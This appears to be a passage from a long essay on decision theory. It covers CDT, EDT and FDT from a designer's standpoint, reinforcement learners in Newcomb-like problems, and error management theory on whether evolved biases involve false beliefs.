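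One of Bermúdez's reasons, as Buchak sets them out, concerns how to describe outcomes. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatened 600 lives. People tended to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option was described as "400 lives are lost", they tended to prefer the gamble, although the options were the same. To predict what people will choose, a theory has to distinguish the two descriptions, but Bermúdez thinks that to assess their choices, it should treat the descriptions as equivalent.

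Another reason concerns plans. Suppose a woman doesn't want to drink tonight, but knows she will want to if she goes to a bar. If she is sophisticated in McClennen's sense, she stays at home, and if she is resolute, she goes to the bar and drinks water. An observer considering the whole evening can assess her by whether she kept to her plan. But Bermúdez doubts that resolution can guide her once she is at the bar. If she now prefers to honour the plan, she is just following her current preferences. If she doesn't, it is hard to see what would motivate her to do so. McClennen would reject this dilemma because he counts the plan itself as a reason.

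Bermúdez then argues that a theory can assess people only if it can also guide them. People's preferences and beliefs ought to satisfy the theory because people deliberate with them, so a theory that nobody could use in deliberation would give no grounds for criticising anyone. Similarly, he argues that if a theory is useful in deliberation because it captures our ordinary notions of belief and desire, it should also be able to explain what rational people do. Since no version of the theory can do all three jobs, he concludes that none can do any of them.

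Buchak finds most of the argument that the jobs conflict convincing, but she doubts that they are inseparable. If they were, a version that failed at one job would also fail at the others, but Bermúdez himself says that some versions can guide an agent but can't assess her. Buchak thinks it more plausible that an observer can assess things the agent can't deliberate about, such as whether she has noticed all her options. On that view, a designer could fault an agent for something the agent couldn't take into account. Alternatively, one could judge an agent only by what she does with the facts available to her, and treat overlooking an option as some other kind of failing.

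## Which agent a designer would build, and how its success is scored

Defenders of FDT argue from success, so they need a measure of success that their opponents could accept. If both sides agreed about which agent a designer should build, they could then ask what that shows about rational choice. In many ordinary situations they would agree, and proving this takes only a few lines.

### When the two standpoints agree

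Suppose a designer and her agent share their aims and prior probabilities. The agent will receive a signal *e* that carries information about the state of the world *s*, and then it will act. Other people may respond to what it does, but not to its policy. Once the agent has received *e*, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a* given *e*) = Σ P(*s* given *e*) × U(*s* and *a*)

Let π(*e*) be the act that policy π fixes for signal *e*. The designer doesn't know which signal the agent will receive, so she averages over all of them:

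V(π) = Σ P(*e*) × EU(π(*e*) given *e*)

Each signal contributes one term to this sum, and what the policy does after one signal has no effect on the other terms. The designer therefore gets the highest total by picking, for each signal, the act with the highest expected utility given that signal, which is also the act the agent would pick. A policy with a worse act for any signal that might arrive has a lower total.

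Okasha (2013), in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, proves the same result for natural selection, with numbers of offspring in place of utilities and the real frequencies of states in place of the designer's probabilities. In his example, an animal is looking for food. Half the time no predator is nearby, a third of the time there is a snake, and a sixth of the time there is a leopard. The table gives the number of offspring the animal gains from each act.

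| | No predator | Snake | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

A signal tells the animal whether there is a predator, but not which kind. An animal that always stays put averages 5 offspring. One that stays when the signal is "safe" and flees when it is "unsafe" averages 5.67, and fleeing guarantees it at least 1. One that climbs instead of fleeing averages 6.33, because the chance of a snake after an unsafe signal is 2/3, so climbing then yields 8/3 offspring on average and fleeing only 4/3. Over time, the climber's descendants should take over the population. The animal doesn't need to calculate any of this, since an instinct to climb at the unsafe signal works just as well.

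Okasha adds that the average number of offspring is the right measure when each animal runs its own risks, as with snakes, but can be the wrong one when a risk such as a harsh winter affects the whole population at once. Suppose that half of all winters are harsh and that the animals live for one year. One type leaves 2 offspring every year, and another leaves 4 after a mild winter and 0.5 after a harsh one. The variable type has the higher yearly average, 2.25, but over one mild and one harsh winter it doubles its numbers (4 × 0.5), while the steady type quadruples them (2 × 2). So the best design may depend on how one scores success, even when nobody is predicting anything.

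### What causal and evidential designers build

The proof assumes that the probabilities of states and signals are the same whichever policy the designer chooses. A predictor makes this false, because a one-boxing program is more likely than a two-boxing one to find a full box.

A designer who follows CDT builds a one-boxer if she writes the program before the predictor makes its forecast, because her choice can affect the forecast. If she writes it afterwards, she builds a two-boxer, because nothing she writes can change the forecast. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a similar reversal for an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. By CDT, a programmer who writes the program before it is copied should make it cooperate, because then both agents will. If she can alter one of the agents after the copying, she should make that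 agent defect.

CDT can therefore tell a designer to build an agent that doesn't follow CDT, which is one way for the theory to be self-effacing.

A designer who follows EDT asks what her choice of program is evidence for. If the predictor foresaw any late changes, choosing a one-boxing program is good news even after the forecast. In the transparent version of the problem, this designer's choice depends on whether she has seen what the boxes contain. The table shows what each designer would have the agent do on seeing both boxes full.

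| When the designer chooses | CDT designer | EDT designer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Leave the thousand | Leave the thousand |
| After the forecast, before seeing the boxes | Take both | Leave the thousand |
| After seeing both boxes full | Take both | Take both |

An agent that follows EDT takes both boxes when it sees the million, so an EDT designer who hasn't yet looked will not build such an agent.

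In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms asked when a decision rule would recommend itself for a whole series of decisions. Meacham (2010) takes up the question in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their aims or fail to follow the rule, since they have obvious reasons to want their later selves to decide differently. Even without these agents, neither EDT nor CDT always recommends itself. EDT fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and CDT fails in a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne devised.

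In their case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, getting through them all in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be thrown out of Eden and lose 10. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so an Eve who follows CDT accepts every piece and ends up with −9. A CDT designer would rather build an Eve who stops after a hundred pieces. The agreement result doesn't apply, because whether Eve is thrown out depends on infinitely many acts together.

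Meacham also discusses a case by Arntzenius in which followers of EDT lose money. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten baseball games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win or lose it. An agent following EDT backs the Red Sox whichever she hears, because that bet wins more if she wins and loses less if she loses. She can expect to win once, lose nine times and end up $7 down. An agent following CDT backs the Yankees every time and can expect to end up $7 ahead. A designer who follows EDT would want her agent to bet as the CDT agent does.

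Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think Eve's disaster shows only how useful it is to be able to bind oneself to a course of action. Meacham replies that someone who could bind herself would be in a different situation, so the usefulness of binding doesn't excuse a theory that leads people to disaster when they can't bind themselves.

Meacham describes a "cohesive" decision theory that tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do. She works out which complete strategy had the highest expected utility by her initial credences, then does what it prescribes for her present situation. Unlike McClennen's resolute agent, she doesn't need to have made a plan. One might object that she should act on what she knows now. Meacham replies that the strategy already prescribes different acts depending on what the agent has learned. If the objection is that only acts with the highest current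 expected utility are reasonable, it assumes the standard theory.

A cohesive agent in effect takes the designer's standpoint towards herself, but someone still has to say which credences count as initial. Her credences as an infant seem an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers those she ought to have if she had no evidence. A real designer doesn't have this problem, because she can use the credences she has when she builds the agent.

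### Acts, policies and source code

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use causal graphs to show what an agent varies under each decision theory. A causal graph of Newcomb's problem contains the agent's decision *D*, the prediction *P* and the utility *U*. A mechanised graph adds a variable for the mechanism that determines each of these. The mechanism for *D* is the agent's decision rule, *R*, which is the same as its policy in a problem with a single decision.

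The decision rule affects utility in two ways. It leads to a decision, and it also influences the prediction, because the predictor bases the forecast on it. If one sets *D* directly, one cuts its connection with *R*, so the prediction stays the same. If one instead learns what *D* is, one gains information about *R* and so about the prediction. If one sets *R*, both the decision and the prediction can change. The expected utilities for the three theories are

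EDT: E(*U* given *D* = *d* and what the agent has observed)

CDT: E(*U* given do(*D* = *d*) and what the agent has observed)

FDT: E(*U* given do(*R* = *r*))

The last formula leaves out the agent's observations. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it compares whole decision rules without taking the current observation into account. CDT and EDT can also have updateless versions, and FDT can have one that isn't.

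| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twins' dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent that leaves the thousand in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem does so because its theory is updateless, regardless of how the theory treats causation. In the twins' dilemma, the agent's choice depends on its theory's account of causation. Updateless CDT treats a change to one twin's rule as a physical change to that twin alone, whereas FDT treats it as a change to both.

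The graph also helps explain why designers differ. A designer who programs one robot before the forecast sets *R*, and her best choice is the one updateless CDT gives. Soares and Fallenstein's programmer sets something earlier, the source code that both copies will run. Her code physically causes both agents' rules, so under ordinary CDT she should make them cooperate. "What a designer would build" is therefore undefined until we specify what she controls and when.

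The theories also need different evidence. To use EDT, an agent could watch similar agents and record how they fared. To use CDT, it could have an experimenter assign acts to those agents at random, as long as the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign decision rules instead. But MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would give an agent the evidence FDT needs. They suggest that updateless EDT might be a good enough substitute, since it and FDT seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

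### One decision or a whole lifetime

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions whether followers of FDT do better. One way to score them is to compare people who face the same choice. By this measure, followers of CDT do better, both among people who have already received a blackmailer's threat and among people who can already see the million.

A designer could also score agents over their lifetimes, which includes the effect of their dispositions on which problems they face. An engineer would do this if she wanted an agent with the most utility overall. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count these effects, and he accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he doesn't think this is a good test of a decision theory. He would rather compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them,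 and selfish agents generally do better with CDT by that test. He admits that he can't prove his test is better, and defenders of FDT have no neutral proof for theirs either.

Even when success is scored over a lifetime, which agent does best depends on the environment. Like MacAskill, Schwarz notes that an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that follows FDT if someone was going to punish it for doing so.

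Schwarz also points out that FDT's recommendations depend on more than the effects of an agent's own disposition. In his Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he might well not exist, so FDT recommends having them.

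Suppose, using invented figures, that a contented life is worth 100 to the son, a miserable life 10 and non-existence 0. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would have only a 5 per cent chance of existing. Following FDT, he therefore compares 10 with 0.05 × 100 = 5, and has children. An engineer who could set only the son's disposition would compare 10 with 100 and make him childless. An engineer who could set both the father's and the son's dispositions would agree with FDT if she scored a son who never exists as 0. But if she averaged only over sons who exist, she would prefer the childless disposition, because the few who existed would be contented.

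One reader objected that the case is impossible. If every man in the family followed FDT and existed only because his father chose to have children, the first would have had no such reason to have children, and the line would have ended with him. Schwarz answered that he never meant the connection between father and son to be perfect. With a looser connection, some followers of FDT face the choice, and he sees no sense in which they do better than followers of CDT. The invented figures suggest that they do better in one sense, but only if the score includes people who were never born.

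### Giving the agent pride

For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and has the sympathy and pride he mentions when discussing evolution. In his blackmail case, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret also comes out, and both suffer. If Donald cares only about his own losses, he will pay, which gives Stormy a reason to threaten him.

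Suppose paying costs Donald $1,000 and exposure costs him $1,000,000. If bringing Stormy down is worth more than $999,000 to him, refusing has the best effects by his own standards, so refusing is rational according to CDT. If Stormy knows this, she leaves him alone. The engineer gets the policy she wants without the agent ever having to do anything it considers irrational.

But pride and FDT don't always lead to the same acts. If a blackmailer threatens everyone, whether or not they are likely to pay, refusing does nothing to prevent her threats, so a follower of FDT pays her. Donald's pride makes him refuse, and he loses an extra $999,000. He may think it was worth it, but an engineer who wanted him to keep his money will not. If the blackmailer instead tries to threaten only people who will pay, Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent still pays, on these figures, if she mistakenly threatens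 more than one refuser in a thousand. Donald refuses however accurate she is.

Schwarz's agent would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though he thinks such situations practically never arise. An engineer who expected one could make the agent dislike taking the thousand more than it values the money. In principle, she could get the agent to follow almost any policy by making it want to. So a policy's usefulness doesn't show that an agent needs a new decision theory to follow it. But a general rule might be simpler to build if she had to add a separate desire for each problem.

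Several researchers have used the same idea to explain emotions that seem to harm the people who have them. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that anger and guilt can commit people to carrying out threats and keeping promises, and that signs such as blushing let others see that commitment. In a 1992 model by the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, people choose what they prefer, but preferences spread according to how much they help people reproduce, so a taste for retaliating even when it leaves them worse off can become common. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, which Schwarz recommends, Skyrms showed that a readiness to reject unfair offers at one's own expense can persist in an evolving population.

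Whether pride helps someone depends on how well others can detect it. Suppose that giving in to a threat reduces reproductive success by 1 unit and refusing reduces it by 5. If a proud person receives a threat with probability *a* and a meek person with probability *b*, pride is an advantage only when 5*a* is less than *b*. If blackmailers can't tell the two apart, *a* equals *b* and the proud do worse. This is true even if there are so many proud people that blackmailers rarely threaten anyone, because the meek are threatened just as rarely and lose less when they are. So the as-if designer faces the same difficulty as Gauthier, whose constrained maximisers also needed others to recognise them.

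### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every environment. They claim only that FDT seems to do best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the dilemma at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this test, but a problem that punishes agents simply for following FDT is not.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this idea is hard to make precise. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people do, but Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be fairer to test followers of CDT against copies of themselves, but they don't know how to make such substitutions in general.

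Schwarz thinks that the word "depends" also favours FDT. A defender of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. A defender of EDT can interpret dependence as evidential, and by that standard EDT will often do better than FDT. FDT does best only on a special reading of "depends", which people who reject FDT have no reason to accept.

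Schwarz later constructed a case to test the condition, and in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* he calls it Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's Problem. Everyone now takes both boxes. Those who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000, and those who would have taken two get $1,001,000.

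Strictly, Revenge fails Yudkowsky and Soares's condition, since the payout depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz replies that the two cases are completely analogous, because in both the demon rewards people for a disposition.

The condition is also awkward for some of FDT's own examples. A person whom nobody blackmails because she would refuse to pay benefits from how she would behave in a situation she isn't in. Blackmail counts as fair only if "the dilemma at hand" includes that situation. But then a life that may contain either Newcomb's problem or Revenge could just as well count as a single dilemma.

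Suppose an agent will face Newcomb's problem with probability *n* and Revenge otherwise, and the demon is always right. An agent disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem can expect *n* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *n*) × $1,000. One disposed to two-box can expect *n* × $1,000 + (1 − *n*) × $1,001,000. The one-boxer does better only if *n* is above about 0.50025. An FDT agent choosing a policy for the whole dilemma would do the same calculation and two-box if *n* were lower. So FDT can cope with Revenge, but whether one-boxing is the better policy depends on how likely the agent is to face each problem.

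A reader told Schwarz that vengeful demons are rare, but that people face decisions much like Newcomb's problem all the time, when they decide whether to trust each other. That seems right, and an engineer should take it into account. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and their reputations, so many of these cases may stop resembling Newcomb's problem once we count everything they want.

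Programmers can build environments that respond to an agent's hypothetical behaviour. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that runs a copy of the agent to test whether it would have acted the same way if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gains a point if it would have and loses one otherwise, so the environment rewards it for ignoring rewards. An agent that learns to ignore rewards because doing so has earned it points is still responding to them. Whether the test is fair again depends on whether the hypothetical history is part of the dilemma.

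### What trial-and-error learners do

An engineer might build an agent without giving it a decision theory. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries various acts, estimates from experience how much reward follows each one, and increasingly favours those with high estimates. Such an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor forecasts.

If the predictor forecasts each particular act with 99 per cent accuracy, the learner finds that taking one box is usually followed by a million and taking both by a thousand, so it learns to take one. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, an early study of this kind from 2016, reports that several simple learners using unmodified standard methods came to choose the acts with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma.

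Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, consider a predictor who responds instead to the learner's policy, meaning its probability of taking each act. If the learner takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, that box contains the large prize of 10 with probability *p*. The other box always contains 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10*p* on average, and taking both earns 10*p* + 5. The learner's overall average is *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*. A designer would want *p* to be 1, for an average of 10. But whatever *p* is, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner gradually learns to take both and ends up with 5.

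Bell and colleagues study learners that keep trying every act, eventually estimate the rewards correctly, and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that for an agent with that policy, no other act would earn more than the ones it takes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops experimenting early can keep taking one box, but only because it never finds out that taking both would earn more.

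Some learners never settle on a policy. In a version of the Damascus problem, Death knows how likely the agent is to go to each city, but not where it will go. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, which gives the agent an even chance of escaping. This is also the only ratifiable policy, but a common kind of learner can't follow it because it almost always takes whichever act has the higher estimate, so its policy keeps changing. Learners can also settle on a poor policy. In a game where two copies each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise, always choosing *b* is ratifiable even though always choosing *a* is better. Some learners do find the best policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their probabilities, which is to choose each option a third of the time.

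An engineer who tests individual acts can make the same mistake. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving may look better because it leads to fewer accidents. But once everyone knows that these cars always drive carefully, people may start cutting in front of them. The engineer needed to know the effect of a policy of careful driving, but the trial only measured the effect of driving carefully for a day.

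A learner may also get its rewards from an overseer who uses a decision theory to judge its acts. Oesterheld (2019) notes that two theories then guide the agent, its own and the overseer's, and works out when each one describes its behaviour. So an engineer may need to know how the overseer calculates the rewards as well as how the agent pursues them.

Designers can instead build the agent to compare policies from the start. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report that their experimental agent finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. The agent considers a set of hypotheses without having to assign each a probability, and chooses the policy whose worst expected result is best. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent records what its policy would have earned in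 them, so its later choices still fit its original evaluation.

This resembles Meacham's proposal, in which an agent keeps judging its strategies by its initial credences. The results come from simple problems. Unlike Bell and colleagues' learners, the agent has a model of the type of environment it is in, so its designers have already done some of the work of recognising that the environment responds to its policy.

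## When evolved biases pay, and whether the beliefs are rational

Natural selection affects what animals believe as well as how they behave. True beliefs are usually useful, since an animal that knows where water is can go and drink. But some psychologists think selection has also made people systematically wrong about certain things, because ancestors who made those mistakes left more descendants. If so, an as-if designer sometimes does best by building an agent whose beliefs go beyond its evidence.

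### Error management theory

In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory to explain why men and women misread each other. A man who wrongly thinks a woman is attracted to him may waste some time, while a man who fails to notice that she is may miss a chance to have children. Haselton and Buss argued that the second mistake left ancestral men with fewer children than the first, so selection favoured men who overestimate women's interest. A woman who wrongly believed that a man would stay might have to bring up a child alone, whereas one who wrongly doubted him usually lost only time. They therefore expected women to underestimate men's willingness to commit.

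Haselton and Daniel Nettle extended the theory in 2006. If one kind of error has done more harm than another over many generations, selection should favour making the less harmful one more often, even if the total number of errors goes up. We should expect people to be quick to mistake sticks for snakes, for example. Engineers set smoke alarms on the same principle, accepting the annoyance of false alarms from burnt toast because missing a small fire can kill people.

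A smoke alarm, however, has no beliefs, only a setting for how much smoke triggers it. An animal might manage its errors in the same way.

### Biased behaviour without biased beliefs

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, distinguish two meanings of "bias". Someone has a behavioural bias if they make one kind of error more often than another. They have a cognitive bias if their beliefs depart systematically from those their evidence supports, which McKay and Efferson take to be the beliefs of someone who updates by the rules of probability. If one error does more harm than the other, that is enough to explain a behavioural bias but not a cognitive one.

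Suppose a deer hears a rustle that may come from a wolf, and let *p* be the deer's credence that it does. The letters in the table stand for positive amounts.

| | No wolf | Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | *b* | −*d* |
| Run | −*c* | *a* |

Staying is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *pd* on average, and running is worth *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Running is therefore better when

*p*(*a* + *d*) > (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*)

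Here *b* + *c* is the cost of running needlessly, which includes both the energy the deer uses and the grazing it gives up. Similarly, *a* + *d* is the cost of staying when there is a wolf. McKay and Efferson call the ratio of the two costs *z*, so that *z* = (*a* + *d*)/(*b* + *c*). Dividing both sides by *b* + *c* gives *pz* > 1 − *p*, so the deer should run when

*p* > 1/(1 + *z*)

| Cost ratio *z* | Run when credence exceeds |
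|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

If missing a wolf is nine times as bad as running needlessly, the deer should run whenever its credence that there is a wolf is above 0.1. When the chance of a wolf is 0.2 and the deer's credence is exactly right, it runs, and four times in five there is no wolf. The deer has accurate beliefs and is doing what is best for it, even though someone watching might conclude that it exaggerates the danger.

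Even a modest increase in *z* above 1 lowers the threshold substantially. Raising *z* from 1 to 2 lowers it by 0.17, while raising *z* from 9 to 99 lowers it by only 0.09. McKay and Efferson's full model also allows for animals that sometimes choose the worse option, especially when the two options are almost equally good. These animals also need less confidence to run as *z* increases.

None of this goes beyond ordinary expected utility theory. McKay and Efferson think Haselton and Nettle obscured this by defining the adoption of a belief partly as behaving as if it were true. On that definition, any deer that runs as if there were a wolf believes there is one.

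McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, give an everyday example of the difference between acting cautiously and holding a false belief. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure it is clear. If they had to bet on whether a car was coming, and a wrong answer either way meant death, they would bet that there was no car. So they look because it takes little effort, not because they falsely believe a car is coming.

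Behaviour alone also can't show which belief is wrong, if one is. Suppose the true chance of a wolf is 0.2 and *z* is 3, so the deer should stay. It will run if it overestimates the chance as 0.3, or if it has the chance right but takes *z* to be 5, which lowers its threshold for running to about 0.17.

### When a false belief could pay

A false belief is useful here only if something prevents the deer from combining accurate beliefs with the right threshold. McKay and Efferson point out that error management theory depends on this assumption and that Haselton and Nettle never state it.

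Suppose the deer can't adjust its threshold to the costs and runs only if its credence is above 0.5. If its beliefs are accurate and *z* is 9, it will stay when the chance of a wolf is 0.2, although it should run. A mutation that multiplies the odds it assigns to a wolf by nine would fix this. The odds of a wolf are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a chance of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1/9. Multiplying by nine gives odds of 1, or a credence of 0.5. The mutant therefore runs whenever the true chance is above 0.1, as an accurate deer with an adjustable threshold would.

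But suppose the deer is starving. Leaving its food when there is no wolf is then as bad for it as staying when there is one, so it should run only if a wolf is more likely than not. If the true chance of a wolf is 0.2, the odds are 0.25. The mutation raises the deer's estimate of those odds to 2.25, which is a credence of 0.69, so the deer runs when it should stay.

| True chance of a wolf | Mutant's credence | Best act when well fed | Best act when starving | What the mutant does |
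|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | Stay | Stay | Stays |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | Run | Stay | Runs |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | Run | Stay | Runs |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | Run | Run | Runs |

Whether the mutation is an advantage depends on how often the deer is starving. Suppose that missing a wolf always does 90 units of harm, and that running needlessly does 10 when the deer is well fed and 90 when it is starving. If the chance of a wolf is 0.2, staying does 18 units of harm on average. Running does 8 on average when the deer is well fed, so the mutation reduces the average harm by 10. When the deer is starving, running does 72, so the mutation increases the average harm by 54. If every rustle were like this, the mutation would be an advantage only if the deer was well fed more than 84 per cent of the time.

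So a false belief can be useful, given a certain constraint and range of decisions. Its usefulness isn't evidence that it's true, as Parfit argued about the woman paid to believe that the earth is flat. A wolf causes the rustle one time in five whether or not the deer has the mutation, so the deer's evidence doesn't support a credence of 0.69. The mutation may still be rational in Kacelnik's biological sense, since it can increase the deer's fitness.

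Some inherited expectations are unbiased. McKay and Efferson note that people may be born with prior probabilities that reflect what their ancestors encountered. If wolves caused a fifth of the rustles in ancestral forests, a deer born with a credence of 0.2 that a rustle is a wolf has in effect inherited some evidence. But selection responds to how harmful errors are as well as to how often events occur. A deer born with a credence of 0.69 might come from a forest where wolves caused most of the rustles, or from one where running away did little harm.

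### Why an animal might be unable to do better

McKay and Efferson suggest two possible constraints, without endorsing either. If the brain is a general-purpose system, being more accurate about one thing might make it less accurate about others. That fits badly with the view, popular among evolutionary psychologists, that the mind is a collection of specialised parts. Alternatively, the circuits needed for accurate inference might use too much energy.

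People use the sound of an approaching object to judge when it will arrive. Haselton and Nettle say it is better to expect the object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to estimate the arrival time accurately and start preparing early. Expecting the object too early is an advantage only if people can't make an accurate estimate.

Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, including Haselton, defend the theory in *The evolution of error* (2013) and give a fuller list of constraints. They argue that brains can't keep track of all the relevant consequences and probabilities. A built-in cognitive bias might use fewer resources than a cautious policy, work faster, or evolve more easily from what the brain already contains. Selection also favours whatever works a little better now, so it may produce a biased belief when reaching a better solution would require generations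 of less successful animals. And since two errors are hardly ever equally harmful, the researchers expect such biases to be very common.

These are good reasons to doubt that animals are perfect calculators, but they don't show why the bias should be in an animal's beliefs. A rule such as "run from any loud rustle" is also quick and takes little computation, and a deer can follow it without believing anything about wolves. To show that selection produced a false belief instead, we would need to know more about that animal's constraints. Bhui and colleagues had a similar worry about psychologists who are free to choose which limits on the mind to assume.

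One of Johnson and colleagues' own examples has the same problem. In a 2011 model by Dominic Johnson and James Fowler, animals that overestimate their strength gain resources that stronger but more cautious rivals don't claim. In one version of the model, overconfidence spreads if the value of the prize is more than one and a half times the harm from a fight. But Johnson and colleagues report that a rational animal with full information would behave the same way if it made a suitable allowance for risk. The overconfident animals need less information, which may be an advantage. Still, we can't tell from the model which kind of animal evolved.

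### Testing for false beliefs

Researchers have tried to test for false beliefs by asking people what they think, or by making both errors equally harmful. In 1982 the psychologist Antonia Abbey had men and women who didn't know each other talk in pairs while others secretly watched. The male observers saw more sexual interest in the women than the female observers did. Both groups watched the same conversations, so it seems at least one of them was biased, but the comparison doesn't show which. McKay and Efferson add that men and women may have had different experiences before the experiment, which could have justified different expectations.

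In a 2009 study by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett, people searched for fruit and other resources on a computer and predicted whether the next attempt would succeed. After a success, they tended to predict another, although the results were as random as coin tosses. Psychologists call this the "hot hand" fallacy, after the belief that basketball players have scoring streaks. Wrongly predicting a success was no worse than wrongly predicting a failure, so a difference in the consequences can't explain the guesses. But McKay and Efferson note that no way of guessing did better than any other. Someone who knew that the results were random could have guessed the same way.

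They suggest telling people in advance that there will be fifty successes and fifty failures in random order. After two successes, 48 of the remaining 98 results are successes, so the chance of another is just under half. Betting on streaks would then earn people less, so continuing to do it would be much better evidence of a false belief.

A larger experiment varied costs and a possible cognitive bias separately. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, recruited 670 people for 20 sessions at the University of Zurich. In each session, one person rolled a die hidden from the others, which made the state "red" with probability 1/3 and "blue" with probability 2/3. The others, usually 34, then guessed the state one at a time, each after seeing a private signal that was right 60 per cent of the time. Each session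 had five rounds, for 3,365 guesses in all.

In some sessions, a correct guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. In others, the stakes rose to 6 francs whenever the state was red. Missing a red state then cost 12 francs, counting the lost winnings, while missing a blue one cost 6, so *z* was 2.

We can work out what someone would do if she used only her own signal and wanted to earn as much as possible on average. After a red signal, her credence in red should be

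(1/3 × 0.6)/(1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 0.43

After a blue signal, her credence in red should be 0.25. When the costs are equal, her threshold for guessing red is 0.5, so she always guesses blue. When *z* is 2, her threshold is 0.33, so she guesses whatever colour her signal shows. Over many rounds, this change in costs would take her from never guessing red to guessing it about 47 per cent of the time, with no change in her beliefs.

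In the experiment, red guesses rose from 16.9 to 58.8 per cent. People guessed red more often than this calculation predicts in both conditions, but the increase of 42 percentage points is close to the predicted increase.

Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger a cognitive bias called hyperactive agency detection. The hypothesis is that people are too ready to suspect a hidden agent behind events, because overlooking an enemy used to be worse than imagining one. In some sessions, the instructions for the red state described gains and losses as rewards and punishments from the experimenters, while those for the blue state said only that the participant's income would rise or fall. If people were biased towards seeing agents, this wording should have led them to guess red more often, but it had no detectable effect.

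This is only weak evidence against the bias, because a few words on a screen may not be enough to trigger it. But the experiment shows how much a difference in costs can change people's behaviour even without a cognitive bias.

Some participants could also see earlier guesses, which had no clear effect on how often people guessed red overall. But when the costs were unequal, guesses within a group became more alike, and some groups came to favour red and others blue. Efferson and colleagues' model produces the same pattern even when everyone learns without bias. A mistake can therefore become common in a group simply because people reasonably learn from each other.

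The model also suggests that a cognitive bias must be quite strong to lead people steadily away from the truth. Suppose a walker keeps glancing at a stick and thinks each glance is right 60 per cent of the time. Each glance that suggests a snake multiplies her odds of a snake by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each one that suggests a stick divides them by 1.5. Without a bias, about 40 glances in 100 would suggest a snake. If a weak bias raises this to 45, stick glances still outnumber snake glances by 10, so her odds of a snake fall by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If a strong bias raises it to 70, she becomes more and more certain that the stick is a snake.

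### Rules that suit one environment and fail in another

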